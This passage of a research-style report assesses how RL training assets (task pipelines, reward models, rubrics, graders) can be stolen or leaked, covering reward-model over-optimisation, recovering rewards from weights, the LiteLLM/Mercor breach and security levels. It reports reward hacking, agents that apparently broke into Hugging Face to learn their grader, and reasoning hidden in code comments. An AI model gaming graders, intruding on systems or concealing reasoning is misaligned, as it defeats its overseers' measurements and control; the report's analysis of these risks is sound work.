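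A fixed set of tasks gets easier as the model improves, but a data-generation pipeline can keep adjusting the difficulty. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) makes an existing task harder, easier or more varied, depending on the current model. It rewrites the instruction, data, solution and tests together, because changing only one of them could make the task impossible to grade.

Lv and colleagues' pipeline adjusts task difficulty based on the model's own attempts. When the model fails a task, the pipeline finds the model's first wrong step and splits the task into easier parts. When the model succeeds at several similar tasks, the pipeline joins them into a harder one. A thief with a weaker model could use the same method to break a leader's hardest tasks into pieces that their model can learn from. Someone who steals both the tasks and the pipeline therefore has much less trouble matching task difficulty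 to their model than someone who steals only the tasks.

Some pipelines also become more productive with use. *CrossEnv* keeps its old environments and combines new ones with them. If any two environments could be combined, 10 would give 45 pairs and 100 would give 4,950. Many pairs wouldn't make sensible tasks, but *CrossEnv* reports that its average cost per candidate generally falls as output grows.

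A pipeline can still lose its exclusivity. SWE-smith's method was still in use in 2026, a year after its publication, but by then it gave its inventors no advantage over the companies that had adopted it. A secret pipeline could also lose its advantage as soon as another team publishes an equivalent. Other teams may find it harder to match a pipeline's private inputs, such as the everyday programming requests from employees that Xiaomi turns into tasks.

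If *AutoGym* is right about tasks written in a single pass, a simple pipeline will also stop producing hard tasks once the model in training catches up with the model writing them. DeepSeek's approach can keep producing hard tasks beyond that point, because a model can sometimes check an answer it couldn't easily find. Tasks without such a check still require a stronger model or human experts.

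## What is a stolen grader or reward model worth?

A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a coding task pass its tests, but some make better design decisions. A developer needs a reward model or a rubric to train a model on such differences, and either could leak without the tasks it goes with. A leaked copy is valuable only as long as its scores stay reliable while a model learns to raise them.

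### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model learns from comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer takes an existing language model, adds a final layer that outputs a single number, and trains it to give the preferred answer the higher number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the usual loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

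*loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))*

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the judge prefers y⁺. If both answers get the same score, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rejected answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training makes a large adjustment toward reversing the order.

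The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change it. A score of 7 therefore means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### What a copy would save

A thief can run a stolen reward model on their own chips to score rollouts for RL on work that no test can check, such as writing or advice. They can also use it to filter data, for example by picking the best of 20 generated answers for SFT. Both uses are cheap. A reward model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, so at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one chip could score about 90,000 answers of 1,000 tokens in an hour. At $2.50 per chip-hour, scoring them would cost far less than paying a person to read them.

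Judging an answer is a different skill from producing one. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. It told correct routes from incorrect ones 99% of the time on new networks, but never produced a correct one when asked to generate routes. A stolen reward model could likewise recognise good work that the thief's model can't yet do reliably, though RL would still depend on the thief's model occasionally producing such work.

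The thief also avoids collecting the comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, extra comparisons help less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of human judges to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained much smaller reward models on those labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The highest true quality they could reach this way grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

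By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 30,000 gives about two-thirds of the improvement from going to 300,000. A plain logarithm fits the results almost as well and gives 63%. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels.

Their explanation treats training as a search for the best of many random draws. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so it can't provide information about more than that. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the expected gain over an average answer has this upper limit:

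*maximum gain = s √(2 ln(1 + 2M))*

This version assumes that every answer in the data is relevant to the prompt. The limit is 4.2 standard deviations for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only about 24%.

A large preference dataset therefore gives its owner a smaller advantage than its size suggests, since a rival could get much of the benefit from a tenth as many comparisons. Even those could be expensive in fields that need specialists. If each took ten minutes of an expert's time at $150 an hour, 30,000 comparisons would cost $750,000. Aouad and colleagues also added prompts as they added comparisons, from two in their smallest dataset to 1,000 in their largest, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts.

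### Optimising against a reward model

A reward model's mistakes matter more during RL than you would expect from its average accuracy, because RL makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are excellent or overrated. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking in which the model being trained exploits errors in a learned score.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect using a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They treated its scores, which they called "gold" scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first, but with enough optimisation it fell while the smaller model's score kept climbing.

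They tracked the amount of optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original's. Writing d for its square root, they found that picking the best of n answers follows this curve:

*gain in gold score = d(α − βd)*

The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Quality would return to its starting level at d = 4, but that would take about 24 million answers, so a thief who only filters data is unlikely to reach that point. RL can move a model much further because each update builds on the last, although Gao and colleagues found that the model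 also has to move further under RL before quality starts to fall.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. A larger language model made little difference to when the peak came. One with 6 billion weights reached its best gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This suggests that a stolen reward model may still be useful to a thief whose language model is bigger than the owner's, though both language models in the experiment belonged to the same family.

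A later experiment shows how misleading the scores can become. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models against a flawed reward model and compared its scores with a separate measure of true quality. They tested standard precautions and their own method, which finds and penalises the features that inflate the score. The flawed model's scores below are the true score plus the reported gap.

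| Training method | Flawed score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 5.38 | 3.52 |
| RL with a KL penalty | 5.20 | 3.78 |
| RL with a penalty for length | 5.17 | 3.85 |
| RL that penalises the inflating features | 4.79 | 4.38 |

The flawed score ranks the four models in the reverse of the correct order, so a thief who had only the stolen reward model would choose the worst one.

The usual precaution is to limit how far the model moves from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting this limit according to the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so ten times as much data justifies raising the limit by about 2.3. A thief may not know how many comparisons were used. They could pay people to check samples of the output and stop training when quality falls, but they would then be buying some of the human judgements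 they had hoped to avoid buying.

Even a well-chosen limit allows only so much progress. A reward model is trained on judges' comparisons of answers like those the owner's model gave at the time. As training changes the model, its answers become unlike any in that data, and the scores become less reliable. The owner can have judges compare the new answers and retrain the reward model before continuing, but a thief with a single copy has to organise the same work or stop. The copy could also be less reliable from the first update, because the thief's model may write differently from the owner's.

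A thief who steals the comparisons instead of the reward model still faces over-optimisation. Some methods tune a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to RL described them well. The comparisons are still more flexible than a reward model, because a thief can combine them with new ones and train a reward model of any size.

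### Recovering a reward from model weights

Someone who has a tuned model may be able to work out part of the reward that shaped it. RL with a reward model often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. Let p0(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and let b be the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the tuned model's probabilities are:

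*p(y|x) = p0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/b) / Z(x)*

Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

*r(x,y) = b ln(p(y|x)/p0(y|x)) + b ln Z(x)*

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward for answer B from the reward for answer A:

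*r(x,A) − r(x,B) = b [ln(p(A|x)/p0(A|x)) − ln(p(B|x)/p0(B|x))]*

Suppose tuning made answer A eight times as likely and answer B half as likely. The difference in reward is b(ln 8 − ln ½) = b ln 16, or about 2.8b. Anyone with both the original and tuned models can read off the four probabilities and calculate this difference. Even without knowing b, they could tell that A had the higher reward and compare the size of this difference with others.

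The formula assumes that RL reached the optimum, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that the holder has the right reference model and that nothing else changed the weights between the two versions. If a developer trained on code tests and a reward model together, the ratio reflects both. The formula doesn't apply to a model trained without a penalty, and some developers use none. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their RL runs.

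Even under ideal conditions, expert behaviour determines a reward only up to an added term that depends on the situation and not on the choice made in it, a standard result set out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). When the choice is a whole answer, the unknown ln Z(x) is such a term. A thief therefore can't tell from the ratio alone whether a good answer to one prompt deserves more points than a good answer to another. This matters little for GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

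Researchers test whether a reward model can be recovered through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models, then tried to reconstruct each one using only sample answers from the models before and after tuning. For each prompt, they mixed one answer from the tuned model with four from the original and trained a new scorer to pick out the tuned model's answer. To do this well, the scorer has to learn what the tuning rewarded.

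The reconstructed scorers agreed with the real reward models on 84% to 88% of answer pairs, and about 50,000 pairs were enough to reach most of that accuracy. To test whether the scorers were good enough for training, Beigi and colleagues went back to the original model and ran RL with them. GPT-4 preferred the resulting models' answers to those of the first tuned models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

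A thief who wants to copy the tuned model has an easier option than reconstructing a reward and running RL on it. In the same study, tuning directly on the two models' answers, with the tuned model's always marked as preferred, worked slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6% against 48.1%. The reconstructed reward is more useful for scoring data or training a different model, but this test covered neither. The method also needs answers from the model as it was before RL, which companies that sell access to a closed model seldom offer.

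In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier test on two very small models they had tuned to avoid toxic language. Their recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy. For the smaller model, the original tuning cut the probability of toxic output on one test from 12.4% to 6.7%, and new training with the recovered reward brought it to 6.2%. When the original tuning had gone badly, the recovered reward for that model was no better than chance, and training on it made the model more toxic than before. Toxicity is also a simple target, and a reward for sound legal advice would probably be much harder to reconstruct.

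Joselowitz and colleagues also found several rewards that classified sentences about equally well but gave them quite different scores. To manage this ambiguity, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a range of plausible rewards, while *Learning from Failures* (2025) uses failure cases to narrow the choice. A thief can tolerate some ambiguity, because any reward that improves their model is good enough.

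Open-weight models already provide a free substitute for a general reward model. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used the logarithm of the ratio between two downloadable models' probabilities as a score, with no training. A pair with 7 billion weights each, given extra instructions for each subject, scored 82.6 on RewardBench, where a reward model must choose the answer that people judged better. Across the 221 pairs tested, comparing a well-tuned model with a much weaker one usually worked better than using the before-and-after pair that the theory favours. RewardBench measures agreement with people, not with the original training reward, so this doesn't refute the formula. It does mean that the true reward behind an open-weight model may be less useful than a convenient approximation.

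Razin and colleagues trained rewards computed from probability ratios and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons. The ratio-based rewards were usually less accurate on paraphrased and translated answers, because they depend more on exact wording. This weakness would particularly affect a thief, since another developer's model will word good answers differently and a reward computed from stolen weights may undervalue them. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the ratio-based rewards did as well or better.

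Some program-based graders can also be reconstructed from examples of successful work. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write candidate reward functions as code, test them against expert demonstrations and improve the best ones. Agents trained with the resulting programs succeeded at tasks involving simulated robots, a simple grid world and Android phones. A thief with recordings of an expert at work might therefore be able to rebuild a grader without seeing the original. However, these tasks have fairly clear goals, and the experiments don't test whether the method could recover the hundreds of checks in a software project's test suite.

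### Rubrics and rented judges

A rubric is much easier to copy. A dozen criteria fit on a page, so an employee could photograph them or retype them from memory. The thief doesn't need to steal the judge, because they can rent or download a strong language model. Unlike a reward model's weights, a rubric also shows why an answer lost points. The thief can correct a criterion, drop one that doesn't suit their product, or use the rubric as a pattern for new tasks.

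A stolen rubric is little help without the task it grades. For example, the criterion that a workbook must agree with its calculation code is of little use without the assignment and the files. Scores also depend on the judge, so the same rubric will reward different work if the owner's judge applies "the mechanics are plausible" strictly and the thief's applies it generously. The judge's instructions are therefore worth stealing too, though a thief with some examples of graded work could probably adjust their own judge's instructions to match.

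A developer can also use another company's model as a grader without stealing a rubric. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Most of the activity it described aimed to copy Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek gave Claude rubric-based grading tasks that made it "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". It made no such claim about Moonshot or MiniMax.

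If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek benefited from Claude's judgement without having any of Anthropic's reward models or weights. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, but it has not published that evidence. It also used the case to argue for export controls, which it already supported.

Anthropic counted just over 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek across all purposes. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls this quite small for training a language model, but notes that untracked use is hard to estimate. The number is also small for grading RL directly, since Xiaomi's model made about 25,000 attempts per update and 150,000 grades would cover about six updates at that scale.

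The exchanges would be worth more if DeepSeek used Claude's judgements to train its own reward model. If a third of the exchanges each produced one comparison, DeepSeek would have 50,000 comparisons. On the curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted, that is enough for about three-quarters of the improvement gained by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The reward model could then score millions of answers without further requests to Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether DeepSeek did this, but the possibility makes the number of exchanges a poor guide to their value.

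### Training to the grader

A leaked grader can do harm even if it doesn't help anyone build a better model. Developers and their customers also use graders to measure ability, and a grader's scores lose their meaning once a model has trained on it. A developer with a copy of the rubric for a test of legal memos could reward its model for mentioning each point in the rubric. The model might learn to mention a filing deadline in every memo without learning to work out which deadline applies. Its score would rise, and a law firm comparing products couldn't tell why. A developer can also do this unintentionally, for example by buying a dataset that includes material from a leaked test.

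Beigi and colleagues studied models that had learned what their graders reward. In one set of experiments, RL had taught a model that long answers score well. The researchers traced the inflated scores to 22 features of the reward model, which fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padding with lists. None of these habits makes an answer more correct. A model with the same habits would also do well on any other test whose judge favours long answers.

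Capable agents may also look for the grader themselves. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their grader worked.

A leak does the most damage when the grader is reserved for testing. The owner of a leaked training rubric can keep using it and check for exploitation with a test not used in training. If that test leaks, the owner has to write and validate a new one before trusting any comparison between its own model and a rival's.

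## How do these assets leak, and can security measures stop it?

Contractors write the tasks and rubrics used to train a model, a vendor checks and stores them, and the developer copies them into its own systems. Any of these people or systems can leak them. In March 2026, hackers broke into the data vendor Mercor in an attack that began with free software that neither Mercor nor its customers had written.

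### The poisoned LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is a library that connects applications to AI models from different companies. Programmers download it nearly 95 million times a month, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, usually from PyPI, the public index of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that someone uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a second, 1.82.8, soon after. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the problem to PyPI, puts the second upload at 10:52. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes.

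At the usual rate, programmers would have downloaded LiteLLM about 88,000 times in 40 minutes, though many of those downloads would have been older versions. The malicious code searched a computer for passwords, cloud login keys and other secrets, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. The second version also contained a file that ran whenever any Python program started, so it could steal secrets even if the computer's owner never used LiteLLM after installing it.

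LiteLLM's maintainers suspect that the attackers obtained their publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran automatically on its own code. Mercor's security thus depended on a tool that LiteLLM used. Security researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP. According to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), the group uses a scanning tool to test which stolen credentials still work, then starts exploring the victim's cloud accounts within 24 hours of confirming them. At Mercor, the intruders reportedly used a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that gives remote staff access to a company's network.

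Mercor confirmed the breach on 31 March and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Hartman calls Mercor the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim.

### What the hackers took from Mercor

Lapsus$, an extortion gang that researchers believe was working with TeamPCP, claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. It said this included about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports a smaller claim of "hundreds of gigabytes". The gang published samples of the data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, describes them as apparent Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's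 AI systems.

The evidence is strongest for personal data. By 23 April, contractors and others had filed at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. One complaint puts the number of people affected above 40,000, while another, described by HR Dive, puts it above 100 and says the exact figure is unclear. A further suit also names LiteLLM and Delve, another Mercor supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*. Mercor disputes the allegations. In the first weeks, it confirmed the break-in and the link to LiteLLM but would not say whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data.

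The evidence that training materials leaked is much weaker. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach compromised customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which relies on reporting by *Wired*, says the hackers may have obtained criteria for selecting data, instructions for labelling it and training strategies. But the article repeats parts of the gang's inventory as fact and dates the LiteLLM releases to 27 March, three days after they actually happened.

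The gang's inventory doesn't list customers' datasets separately, but that is only weak evidence that they weren't taken. At 50 kilobytes each, 10,000 tasks would take up half a gigabyte, or about 0.05% of the size of the source code the gang claimed to have. Slack messages can also contain a project's instructions. If the plaintiffs are right about the screenshots, some could show tasks and rubrics on contractors' screens, so a single screenshot could expose both a worker and a customer.

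Mercor's customers reacted in different ways. Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely and later confirmed to *The Wall Street Journal* that it was investigating. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor after $10 billion Silicon Valley* reports that other large developers were reconsidering their work with the vendor. Meta's pause suggests that it took the risk to its training plans seriously, but a company that didn't yet know what it had lost would also pause.

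Mercor has since said that the breach had very little effect on customers' data. Outsiders can't check this, but its customers can check some of it, and they kept buying. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $500 million in September 2025 to about $2 billion in June 2026, three months after the breach. Customers who believed they had lost their most valuable methods might have left, although some may have had no other vendor that could do the work.

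### Leaks through people and everyday tools

The Mercor attack used common methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal an algorithmic insight and asked experts which kinds of attacker could use each one. The experts thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees or poisoned software. Such attacks need little skill because they rely on ordinary mistakes by the defender.

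The experts worried most about people. An engineer might describe a grading method at a conference, or a contractor might discuss a project with a friend who works for a competitor. Six of the 44 methods are specific to insights, and most of these involve watching or talking to someone who knows the secret, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing information out of an employee in conversation. A rubric is short enough to steal this way, unlike a trillion model weights.

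Data vendors use large numbers of contractors, many of whom work from home. TechInformed reports that, according to Mercor's help pages, projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion, so instructions and drafts may sit in several online services. An expert who writes tax tasks probably sees little beyond those tasks. A project manager can see the instructions given to everyone, which may reveal which weaknesses a developer is trying to fix, so the manager's account is a better target than any single contractor's.

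Monitoring for leaks can also create new material to steal. The plaintiffs say that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers. Monitoring makes sense for a vendor that wants to stop people from copying tasks, but an archive of screenshots is a second copy of the work that the vendor also has to protect.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a risk from AI tools used inside a company. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may answer an employee's question with material from a project the employee isn't allowed to see. Restricting a folder to a few staff may therefore not protect its contents if the assistant can read the folder and other employees can use the assistant.

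### Leaks through the finished model

A developer can also leak training material by releasing a model. After SFT, a model may closely reproduce some of the worked examples it was trained on, especially those it saw many times. Someone who has the weights can look for these examples by giving the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and letting it continue. If training covered users' requests as well as the answers, the model will write something that resembles a request from its training data. They can then have the model answer that request, and repeat the process as often as they like.

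Without the original dataset, the searcher can't easily tell a memorized example from an invented one. This may not matter much to someone who wants training data, since an invented request with a good answer is useful too. Training on such examples is close to ordinary distillation. The difference matters more to the dataset's owner, because a memorized example might contain a client's confidential document.

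RL exposes less of the vendor's work than SFT does. Its updates change the probabilities of tokens the model itself wrote, so the model isn't trained to recite the task. The hidden tests and the rubric normally never appear in the text the model processes, so it can't quote them, although a released model's behavior might show that its developer rewarded long answers. Developers lose some of this protection when they turn successful rollouts into SFT examples. A rollout record contains the instruction and the contents of any files the model opened. If training includes that text, the model may reproduce pieces of it.

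A company that sells access to a closed model can limit requests, block suspicious accounts and filter outputs. Anthropic's report of thousands of fraudulent accounts suggests that determined users can get around these measures for a while. The owner of an open-weight model has no such controls after release, so it has to remove repeated examples and confidential documents before training.

### Which assets are easiest to protect?

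Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assess insights by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily an insight leaks, and transferability and shelf life affect how much it is worth to a thief. The researchers don't rate individual assets, but their properties can also be applied to the materials described here.

| Property | Model weights | Environment suite | Rubric | Dataset of worked examples | Data-generation pipeline |
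|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2 terabytes for a trillion weights | Gigabytes to terabytes with system images, much less without | A few kilobytes | About 14 gigabytes for 3.5 billion tokens | Small files plus know-how |
| Who needs access | A few administrators; others can use the model without the files | Builders, checkers and training engineers, often at two companies | Authors, reviewers and graders | Contractors, vendor staff and the buyer's engineers | The team that runs and repairs it |
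| Medium | Files on servers | Files and running services | File, screen, paper or memory | Files | Code, prompts and staff experience |
| What outsiders can observe | The model's outputs | Hints from what the model does well | Hints from the model's habits | Possibly some of the examples | Little, unless the owner publishes the method |
| Transferability | High, with suitable hardware | Depends on the thief's tools and model | High, if the thief also has the task | High for a weaker model | High, with a capable model and similar inputs |
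| Shelf life | Until a better model is available | Months for a leader, longer for a follower | As long as its tasks remain useful | Until the thief's model matches the source | Potentially years, but less if others publish an equivalent |

A reward model's weights can leak in the same ways as any other model's, though a small reward model is much easier to move than a leading model.

Access is probably the most important difference between weights and the other assets. People can use a model without holding its weights, so a developer can keep the file on a few servers. RAND's framework for weights requires this from its second level upwards and bans copies on laptops. But a person can't write or correct a rubric without reading it, and each reader can take its contents with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same comparison for insights in general, and conclude that a developer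 can reduce the number of places where an insight exists but probably can't isolate it completely.

The table also simplifies the environment suite. Most of the suite's size comes from system images, and for coding tasks much of the software in them is public. A thief could take only the instructions and tests and rebuild the images. For a simulated company, the thief would also need to take the invented emails and financial records, because those are private.

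### Limits on outgoing traffic

A developer can slow the theft of weights by limiting how much data leaves its servers. At 1 gigabyte a day, stealing a 2-terabyte file of weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. At the same limit, the 14-gigabyte dataset would take two weeks, 10,000 tasks of 50 kilobytes each would take half a day, and a 4-kilobyte rubric would take about a third of a second. Compression would further shorten the times for text.

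The developer would have to cut outgoing traffic to about 11 bytes a day to make stealing the rubric take a year. Nobody could send an email under that limit. Even then, an employee could photograph the screen or repeat the criteria over the phone.

Theft is also hard to distinguish from normal work. Vendors have to deliver tasks to customers, and contractors have to open them. Some environments connect to outside services during training, as Prime Intellect's web-research environment does with its search provider. A developer can cut an environment off from the internet only if it removes such tasks or builds internal copies of the services. Traffic limits are still worth having because they may stop someone from taking a whole collection of system images or 3 terabytes of video, but they give very little protection to the smallest assets.

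### Assets that fall between the security standards

RAND's 2024 framework covers model weights. Its 2026 framework covers insights, such as ways of curating data, but not raw datasets, so a purchased collection of tasks may fall outside both. In an environment suite, the 2026 framework covers the methods for preventing reward hacking, which are know-how, but not the invented company records, which are data.

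The 2026 framework is also written for frontier model developers. It lists vendors with access to sensitive information as a route for attack and recommends that developers check their software suppliers. But Mercor's customers would have had to require similar protection from Mercor, or send it less data, because securing their own offices couldn't have prevented the breach.

A separate project aims to develop a standard for Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes about 50 participants working on machines, networks, software, suppliers and personnel. It cites RAND's work on weights as the blueprint and doesn't mention datasets, rubrics or environments. Stronger networks and better vetting would protect them on the developer's premises, but wouldn't protect a copy in a vendor's Slack workspace.

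### What the security levels would cost

RAND's five security levels for insights correspond to five kinds of attacker, each with more time and money than the one before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that defending against them disrupts daily work, but they don't estimate the cost in money.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
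| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders | Minimal |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted disks, access by role, sharing research only with teams that need it | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices, limits on copying and screenshots | Noticeable |
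| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, travel rules | Changes how the company operates |
| 5 | 1,000 experts with years and up to $1 billion | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe |

RAND claims less for level 5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

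From level 2 upwards, the main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that nobody has all of them. At level 2, a team avoids sharing sensitive work with people who don't need it. Level 3 adds named compartments, lists of authorised people and software that enforces them. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee should be able to reach only one. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments.

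This would be hard for a team that trains models. Whoever decides how much law, coding and mathematics to include needs results from all three. A company could give that person scores without the underlying tasks, but Cursor's staff found problems such as reasoning hidden in code comments by looking at what the model did. A strict division would leave fewer people able to notice that a reward in one compartment had caused bad behavior in another.

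If a company has 200 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, security rules that slow them by 10% cost it about $20 million a year, as much as 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each. The rules could still be worthwhile because they would protect everything the researchers work on, but adopting them just to protect one collection of tasks would make little sense.

The task collection would cost $2 million to $20 million to buy, while an operation at the level of a criminal gang costs up to $1 million. On cost alone, stealing it could be worthwhile, so level 3, which is meant to stop gangs such as Lapsus$, looks like a reasonable minimum for a vendor with a large catalogue.

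Isolated facilities also fit these assets badly because they can take too long to set up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the buildings and vetted staff for level 5 can take years to arrange. If tasks challenge a leading model for only months, the ones a company wants to protect today will probably be out of date by the time the building opens. The company might still want the facility for its weights, its future tasks and the methods it uses to make them. The Security Level 5 task force hopes to let developers switch to that level within three to six months of deciding to, but developers would need to prepare much of it in advance.

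RAND based the levels on expert opinion, combining published cases with ratings from twenty specialists who took part in the main workshop and follow-up interviews in 2025. The specialists largely agreed on the first two levels. At the higher levels, those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and radio shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states. Nobody has tested the complete levels on a company that makes training environments.

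### Fixed software versions and short-lived credentials

Specifying the exact version of each package to install is inexpensive, and it worked during the LiteLLM attack. Customers who ran the project's official Docker image were unaffected because the image specified these versions. Programmers who requested the newest version while the malicious ones were available received the credential stealer. This evidence is unusually direct because both groups used the same product on the same day.

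RAND's security levels first include fixed dependency versions at level 3. The LiteLLM case suggests that smaller vendors should adopt them too, since they cost little. However, fixed versions delay security fixes, and someone still has to review each new release before approving it. Waiting even one day before installing new releases would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI blocked within the hour. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the maintainers had deleted them by 16:00 UTC.

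Credentials that expire quickly could have limited the damage later in the attack. If TeamPCP needs up to a day to begin exploring a victim's systems, a key that lasts an hour will usually have expired by then, unlike one the company replaces monthly. If the gang's inventory is accurate, the intruders reached source code, user records and interview videos in the same break-in. Separate access controls would have made them break into each one separately, but would also have slowed Mercor's own staff.

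### In-house work and splitting projects among vendors

A developer that makes its own tasks avoids the risk of a vendor leaking them. A break-in at Mercor wouldn't expose those tasks, and no outside sales team would learn what the developer wants. The tasks could still leak through the developer's employees, its contractors or the free software on its computers. The developer would also need to recruit the doctors and lawyers that a vendor already has. It therefore makes most sense for a developer to produce the tasks that reveal its plans in-house and buy more routine ones.

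Splitting a project among vendors has a less obvious effect. Suppose that each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, independent of the others. A developer with a single vendor has a 5% chance of losing everything. If it divides the work equally among 12 vendors, the chance that at least one suffers a breach is:

*1 − 0.95^12 = 46%*

Each breach now exposes only a twelfth of the work, so the expected loss is still 5% of the total. The developer now faces a much larger chance of a small leak instead of a small chance of a very large one. That helps if the secret lies in the whole collection, such as the mixture of skills a new model will learn, but hurts if any single piece would give the secret away.

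The breaches also may not be independent. Thousands of companies used LiteLLM, so one poisoned release could have reached several vendors at once. Splitting works better when the vendors use different software and don't share a project workspace. RAND asks for separate suppliers for different compartments, but only at level 5. Anthropic reportedly buys from many environment companies, which would give it some of this protection.

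### Hosted environments

A vendor can keep an environment on its own servers and let the customer's model work in it through an interface. The customer never receives the grader or the hidden tests, so its engineers can't steal those files from their employer. When the contract ends, the vendor closes the account, and the customer can no longer get new attempts scored.

But the customer still sees every instruction, the results of every action and the final score, and it can keep them all. Xiaomi's 25,000 attempts per update, at 100,000 tokens each and four bytes per token, would produce about 10 gigabytes of records. The customer could later use the successful attempts for SFT, or have its own engineers write new graders for the instructions.

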